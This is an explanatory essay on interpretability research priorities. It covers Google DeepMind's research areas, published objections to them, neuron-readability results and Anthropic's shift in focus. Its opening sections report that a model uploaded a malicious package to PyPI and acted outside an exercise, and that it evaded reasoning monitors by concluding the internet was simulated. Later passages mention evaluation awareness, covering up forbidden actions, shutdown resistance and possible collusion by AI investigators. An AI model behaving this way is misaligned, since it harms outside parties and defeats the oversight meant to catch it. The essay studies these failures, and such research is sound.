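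In the most serious of these incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of the evidence. Anthropic then reran the model from different points in the transcript, giving it stronger signs that the internet was real. In reruns from one of these points, the model wrote that the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11% without the stronger signs, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way.

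Plain statements worked better. When the record included an explicit line that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated route. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since. Written limits do work, but they can quickly become less effective as the model keeps acting. This supports the commenter's worry more than the investigator's hope.

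Anthropic also examined model internals by translating activations into text and measuring how closely an activation resembled the average one that comes before a given word. The results weakly suggested that what Mythos 5 wrote was sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them, so most of the evidence came from reading transcripts, editing them and asking questions. This fits the Google DeepMind team's view that interpretability researchers have useful skills beyond working with internals, but it means the conclusions depend on models' own accounts of themselves.

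Good behaviour was harder to explain than bad behaviour. In 100 simulated exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic suggests better training may have helped. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of samples. Both explanations fit the newer models' results, which is the same problem that arises when trying to exonerate a model.

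### Finding the step that mattered

The PyPI transcript contains 1,881 actions, and a person trying to explain it has to decide where to look. Most interpretability tools don't help with this because they analyse a single forward pass, the run through the model's layers that produces one token. Google DeepMind illustrates the difficulty with the example of a model solving a maths problem. The model doubts its first approach and starts again. Forty sentences into the second approach, it has the correct answer. It spends fifteen more sentences checking, repeats the answer and then gives it to the user.

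The forward pass that produced the final answer probably just copied it from the reasoning. The answer appears there twice, and the model may have relied on either occurrence. Even if a researcher traces the first occurrence to the two sentences before it, the hard part may have come earlier, when the model doubted its first approach or chose the second.

Studying every pass at once is no easier, because 1,000 tokens of reasoning allow about a thousand times as many sequential steps as a single pass. Some tools trace an output back through the layers on the assumption that a later layer never affects an earlier one. That assumption holds only within a single pass, because layer 40 helps determine the next token, which then enters the model at layer 1. The model also picks each token partly at random, so tools that track small, smooth changes can't track them through that choice.

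Editing the text also causes problems. If a researcher changes one sentence and keeps the rest, the model continues from text it would not have written. If the model rewrites the rest, the new version may be too different to compare with the old one.

The team supervised two projects, "Thought Anchors" and "Thought Branches", that deal with this by comparing many continuations. Thought Anchors treats each sentence as depending on earlier ones and tests those connections by intervening. In Thought Branches, researchers keep the reasoning up to some point and have the model write the rest repeatedly. To measure a sentence's importance, they compare 100 continuations that start just before it with 100 that start just after it.

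Suppose, with invented numbers, that 42 of the 100 continuations from before the sentence reach the correct answer, and 81 of the 100 from after it do. The difference is 0.81 − 0.42 = 0.39. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is

√(0.42 × 0.58/100 + 0.81 × 0.19/100) ≈ 0.06.

Keeping this sentence made a correct answer more likely. The difference is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

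However, the method compares each sentence with whatever the model would otherwise have written at that point, which may include the same idea in other words. A step that the model nearly always writes will therefore score close to zero, even if the solution depends on it. Researchers would also need other tools to identify which computation inside the model produced the sentence. The method takes a lot of computing, since scoring all 116 sentences in the maths example would require 11,700 continuations. At the usual 5% threshold, about six of those sentences would look important by chance even if none were.

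Researchers can also find clues by comparing models. In another project the team supervised, models before and after reasoning training differed mainly in a few behaviors, such as going back to correct a mistake. The earlier models could do this when forced to write "wait", but they were poor at timing it on their own. The moments when a model changes its approach are therefore a sensible place to start an investigation.

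Researchers can use resampling to study misconduct if they count attacks instead of correct answers. In one of the incidents Anthropic studied, an internal research model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real. The model usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript, so the original transcript alone would have made it look more careful than it was.

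### Practice cases and AI investigators

When a model misbehaves in a real incident, researchers have no known answer to check their explanation against. Marks and colleagues therefore trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. Google DeepMind regards this as a proxy task for understanding a model, and lists extracting a hidden goal as one of the successes of sparse autoencoders. Cywinski and colleagues have since released models with secrets for others to practise on.

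An exercise like this is imperfect practice for real cases because the investigators are looking for a goal that somebody put there. Their success doesn't show how often they would report a problem in a model that has none, which matters just as much when deciding whether to raise an alarm. A goal that researchers add in a short period of extra training may also be easier to find than one that develops over a model's whole training.

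Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that demand for such investigations is growing at Anthropic. People can't read everything, so Google DeepMind proposes AI agents that would test what drove a flagged action by changing its circumstances and using interpretability tools. These agents would use too much computing to run often, but would cost less than human investigators. The team recognises that an agent might collude with the model it is investigating, but expects this risk to be easier to manage on narrow tasks, for example by using weaker models that people have more reason to trust.

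Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents text translations of activations, and these agents did better on practice cases than agents without them. Results on real incidents are mixed. Anthropic left its first search to agents, which missed a group of transcripts that included a fourth incident. A later scan covered 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found all four known incidents and no others as serious. That is encouraging, though nobody knows what the scan missed.

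Judging a model's motives is harder than finding the transcript. Anthropic tested new AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors caught the other incidents Anthropic tested but would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that the internet was simulated. Anthropic's staff had reached much the same conclusion in July.

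## Choosing research by its route to safety, and the objections

Investigations like these belong to model biology, one of eleven research areas that Google DeepMind recommends. The team finds its areas in two ways. One is to start from a theory of change and work backwards to a problem that needs solving. For example, if developers need to know whether a model was scheming, researchers have to learn how to determine what drives a model's behaviour. The other is to start in a robustly useful setting, which doesn't require confidence in any single theory of change.

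| Starting point | Research area | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | Model biology | What drove this harmful action? |
| Theory of change | Directing training | Can researchers change what a model learns without changing its data? |
| Theory of change | Monitoring | Can a probe catch sabotage? |
| Useful setting | Reasoning models | Which step in a long chain of thought mattered? |
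| Useful setting | Automation | Can AI agents do interpretability research? |
| Useful setting | AI psychology | Does a model believe a false fact that researchers trained into it? |
| Useful setting | Proxy tasks | Which problems in today's models resemble future ones? |
| Useful setting | Unusual behaviours | What does a model do that nobody thought to look for? |
| Useful setting | Dataset mining | What patterns run through thousands of transcripts? |
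| Useful setting | Model comparison | What did a round of training change? |
| Useful setting | Applied work | Will people outside the field use this tool? |

The division is loose, since the team says model biology and better probes would also be useful from several perspectives. The useful settings are partly a precaution in case the team is wrong about how AGI will become dangerous, since a better understanding of long written reasoning will probably be worth having anyway.

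### The areas in practice

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin ran the team's comparison of models before and after reasoning training. The reasoning model wrote solutions, and at each token they measured how far the two models' predictions differed. The measure, KL divergence, can be written as

D = Σ *p(t)* ln(*p(t)*/*q(t)*),

where *p(t)* is the probability the reasoning model gives to token *t*, *q(t)* is the probability the earlier model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reasoning model gives "Wait" a 60% chance and the earlier model gives it 2%. Treating all other tokens as one alternative, D is about 1.7. If the two chances were 50% and 45%, D would be about 0.005.

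Large differences were rare and occurred mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". Venhoff and Arcuschin then built a hybrid in which the earlier model wrote the text and the reasoning model only determined when to go back and correct a mistake, at which point a steering vector pushed the earlier model to do so. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which supports the idea that the earlier model mainly lacked the ability to time these corrections. The result does not explain how the reasoning model identifies when to go back, because the hybrid relied on that model for the timing.

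Dataset mining can start with less of a plan. Anything that reinforcement learning strengthened in Gemini 3 Pro probably appeared somewhere in its training transcripts, unless it came from an earlier stage of training. The team searched those transcripts with the tentative aims of finding strange behaviour and seeing whether this training causes evaluation awareness. They found some evaluation awareness, along with signs of frustration that included a text drawing of someone flipping a table. To show that training caused either behaviour, researchers would also have to check whether training had rewarded it. Google DeepMind says the search was much less productive before it had an aim.

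Building a proxy task or finding the flaws in one can be a project in itself. In Marks and colleagues' hidden-goal exercise, the investigators received a dataset that included a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents, which had been used to train the goal into the model. Some successful solutions were therefore elaborate text searches, which might not work on a model that acquired its goal another way. A better version could withhold that data. Researchers can also make a task harder so that it resembles a future problem. For example, to simulate studying an AI whose output is too advanced for people to judge, they can avoid reading the model's output themselves and show it only to a weaker model.

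Applied work has a simpler test, which is whether people outside interpretability use the result. A probe that screens prompts for misuse passes if a product team chooses to run it. If someone adopts it because interpretability is exciting, that is little evidence that it works. The team supports applied work even without a clear route to AGI safety. It expects that a group that keeps making current models safer will have done something valuable by the time AGI arrives, even if many of today's ideas about AGI turn out to be wrong.

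### Advice for starting a project

The vision post recommends spending a few days on simple methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, steering and probing, before trying anything elaborate. Simple methods are quick to test, and each extra layer of complexity adds settings to tune and places for bugs. A new method makes sense when the simple ones have failed on a well-chosen task, and it must then beat them on that task.

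Exploration should have a time limit, which the team sets at about two weeks for its own work. Researchers should stop every few days to ask what the main idea is. At the end, they should look for a proxy task that could show they are wrong, and if they find none, they can extend the limit once. The test should also make sense outside interpretability. For example, "Steering with this vector increases blackmail" is better evidence than a finding that some autoencoder component appears to represent testing.

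The team often advises newcomers to start with a tentative proxy task and revise it after a few days, because open exploration takes more judgement. It also tells them to check that a project suits their skills. If neither studying a model's internals nor carefully explaining its behaviour would help, an interpretability researcher should probably work on something else.

The team's main success story did not follow this advice. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. In another project under Lindsey, Christina Lu's team spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before finding a direction in activation space that seemed to represent the model's assistant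 character. They had a clear task only after that, which was to test whether holding the model to that direction made it harder to jailbreak.

Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team of five has early access to new frontier models, where there is a lot to find, and unusually good judgement about what to pursue. Most newcomers have neither, so a time limit may still be right for them. But the argument for time limits is based mainly on Google DeepMind's own experience of wasting months, not on a comparison of projects with and without limits.

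### AGI safety comes first

The case for choosing research this way has four main premises. Most of the published objections were to the vision post, but they apply here to varying degrees because the premises also determine which areas the team recommends.

The team's priority is to make AGI go well. The computer scientist David Bau questioned that priority in a talk at a research workshop in December 2025, published as *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). Bau gives three reasons to study AI models: to detect deception, to help people learn from what AI knows, and to find out what thinking is. Bau considers the second the most important but defends the third in the talk, using the example of Galileo, who built a telescope from Venetian glass, then prized for spectacles, and pointed it at the sky when there was no practical reason to.

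A reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the great questions of his time, and Bau agreed and added that context. The example therefore supports curiosity guided by a large question, which is close to what Google DeepMind means by exploring a useful setting. The team accepts that people who want scientific understanding for its own sake need theories of change less, but thinks they should still test their insights on objective tasks. The remaining disagreement is about goals, and it matters more for this post than for the vision post because its routes to safety leave out what people might learn from AI.

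### Work should pay off within about ten years

Google DeepMind especially values work that would pay off in two to five years, because it thinks AGI could plausibly arrive that soon. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the vision post that the most important breakthroughs rarely have a theory of change in advance. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. He expects that considering only plans with a ten-year payoff would steer people away from such discoveries.

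Ngo wants more scientific work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and that would let people know beforehand that a safety method will work. Ngo thinks ambitious interpretability was attempting this, while pragmatic interpretability seems more like engineering and could drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Ngo made this objection to the vision post, but it fits "How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?" better, because one of Google DeepMind's stated aims is to persuade the people who would have to act on a warning.

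Rohin Shah, whose long discussions with the team influenced the vision post, answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. He thinks chain-of-thought monitoring, AI control and the study of reasoning models could each prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of that in advance. He also pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" includes a lot of what most people call science. Ngo replied that reducing risk this way means getting lucky, and that such work can also do harm. Shah accepted that any part of the field might make things worse, but he expects the overall effect to be positive.

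The examples of Newton and Darwin don't settle how well open-ended research works, because people remember the projects that succeeded and forget most of the others. The team concedes that undirected exploration might produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. They argue only that the next researcher should be more pragmatic, because curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies. This argument depends on how many people do each kind of work, and the team finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering has too many people working on it.

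### Feedback prevents self-deception

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which a member of OpenAI's interpretability team published in a personal capacity on 5 December 2025, accepts the need for feedback but argues that ambitious work has its own ways of getting it. Researchers can write an explanation of when part of a model is active, replace that part's real activations with ones simulated from the explanation, and see whether the model still performs as well. They can also propose a circuit, a small set of components that produces some behaviour, and test whether it is sufficient by disabling everything else and checking whether the behaviour remains.

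Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to progress to stricter ones. Google DeepMind would judge such work by what it achieves on practical tasks, and its experience with the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders is a fair reason to do so. A circuit test is more informative than a reconstruction score because it checks a claim about what causes a behaviour, but it doesn't show whether knowing the cause is useful.

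*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay directed at the vision post, makes nearly the opposite complaint. It argues that interpretability researchers take on the extra work of studying model internals, then compete against black-box methods that don't require it. The projects that survive are the ones that beat those methods, whether or not they explained anything. The essay advises researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving a metric.

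The vision post had already argued that a proxy task can measure understanding. For instance, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make it answer harmful requests, and researchers can test this. But the essay is right that trying simple methods first limits how much researchers learn about a model's internals. The team stopped investigating Gemini's resistance to shutdown once reading and prompting had given an answer. That was reasonable for the team's purpose, but it meant they did not learn how the model weighed its instructions internally.

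The essay also says that natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, fail both standards, because nobody can trace a description to the part of the activation that led to it, and the description may be made up. That is too harsh about their practical value, since the descriptions helped AI agents audit a misaligned model.

Another commenter on the vision post accepted the need for tasks but disputed the preference for ordinary models. The commenter argued that future models may have far more information about how people test them, so a method that works today could fail on them. For example, writing the first words of a model's answer is a good way to extract secrets now, but a more capable model might check for it. The commenter suggested teaching a model about this trick and testing whether it still worked. The reply was that models trained this way are good for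 testing one specific prediction but poor for exploration, because a researcher may end up studying quirks of the artificial training. The objection matters for "How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?" because eight of its eleven areas come from useful settings. The post partly accommodates the objection by listing the construction of such models under proxy tasks.

### Partial understanding is enough

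Steering made Sonnet 4.5 less likely to recognize tests, although nobody fully understood what the steering did inside the model. *An Ambitious Vision* objects that a method people don't understand can stop working without warning, like software fixed by trial and error. It argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers should know why a method works. Google DeepMind expects the first dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, and notes that much existing interpretability research wouldn't transfer to very different systems either.

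*An Ambitious Vision* also points to progress. A 2022 study explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. The author and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this in new models that they trained to have few connections, so the comparison is weaker evidence about models already in use. The author thinks the method could be extended to those models.

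One commenter asked what full understanding would mean, since no person could keep every detail of a large model in mind. If full understanding means only better-supported answers to particular questions, it is hard to distinguish from the goal of pragmatic interpretability. Another commenter argued that the pragmatic approach is limited because when developers use a signal from a model's internals to decide how to train it, they encourage models in which the signal no longer reveals the problem it was meant to detect. Deeper understanding might remain reliable for longer. This objection applies most strongly to the post's proposal to use internals during training.

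### Are neurons readable after all?

Results from 2026 challenge one of the team's reasons for thinking full understanding is far off. Many neurons, the individual units of a network, seemed to respond to unrelated things. One in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers built sparse autoencoders largely to separate those concepts.

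Some researchers kept studying neurons directly. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeated an earlier case study using a model's own neurons in place of learned components and got similar results. In October, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the classic evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped to produce, was a mistake. In Cammarata's view, weak tools and flaws in the early image model's design made neurons look messier than they were. Cammarata adds that many neurons start by detecting one thing and come to detect related things. For example, one that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

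Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, suggest that roughly 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata cautions that the new figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes.

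In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more exact tests on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. For strong activations, values simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from disabling the neuron.

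The simulation is the better evidence, because telling relevant passages from random ones can be easy. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give separate support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They studied what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

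IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nanda disputes Goodfire's conclusion and says it stretches the word "readable" too far. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) says Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

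Both sides could be right about different things, since knowing what each neuron responds to does not explain how millions of activations combine into a decision. Potts and Hilton were responding to the October essay, and the experiments published in November make "hunch" a less fair description. Goodfire's results weaken part of the team's case, though Goodfire was attacking the theory of superposition rather than Google DeepMind's way of choosing research. Researchers who read neurons directly don't lose information to an autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, but they still face long chains of thought and networks that compensate when someone disables a part. Tigges and colleagues find strong activations easier to describe than weak ones, which fits the team's picture of an understandable structure with a messy remainder.

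### Anthropic's change of priorities

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists the approach under that name as a research agenda of its own. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its main focus over the previous year from fully explaining neural networks to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, a shorter horizon than Google DeepMind's ten years.

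Lindsey's reasons come from Anthropic's experience with recent models. The company increasingly needs to explain real misbehaviour, such as attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may also reveal less in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore focuses on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

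These priorities closely match the post's, but this is weak evidence that the post caused the change. Lindsey's team was already doing such work in 2025, and Google DeepMind used it as a model for its own approach. Anthropic's team will also continue some basic science, studying how models think, at several levels of detail, and how training on some situations affects what a model does in others.
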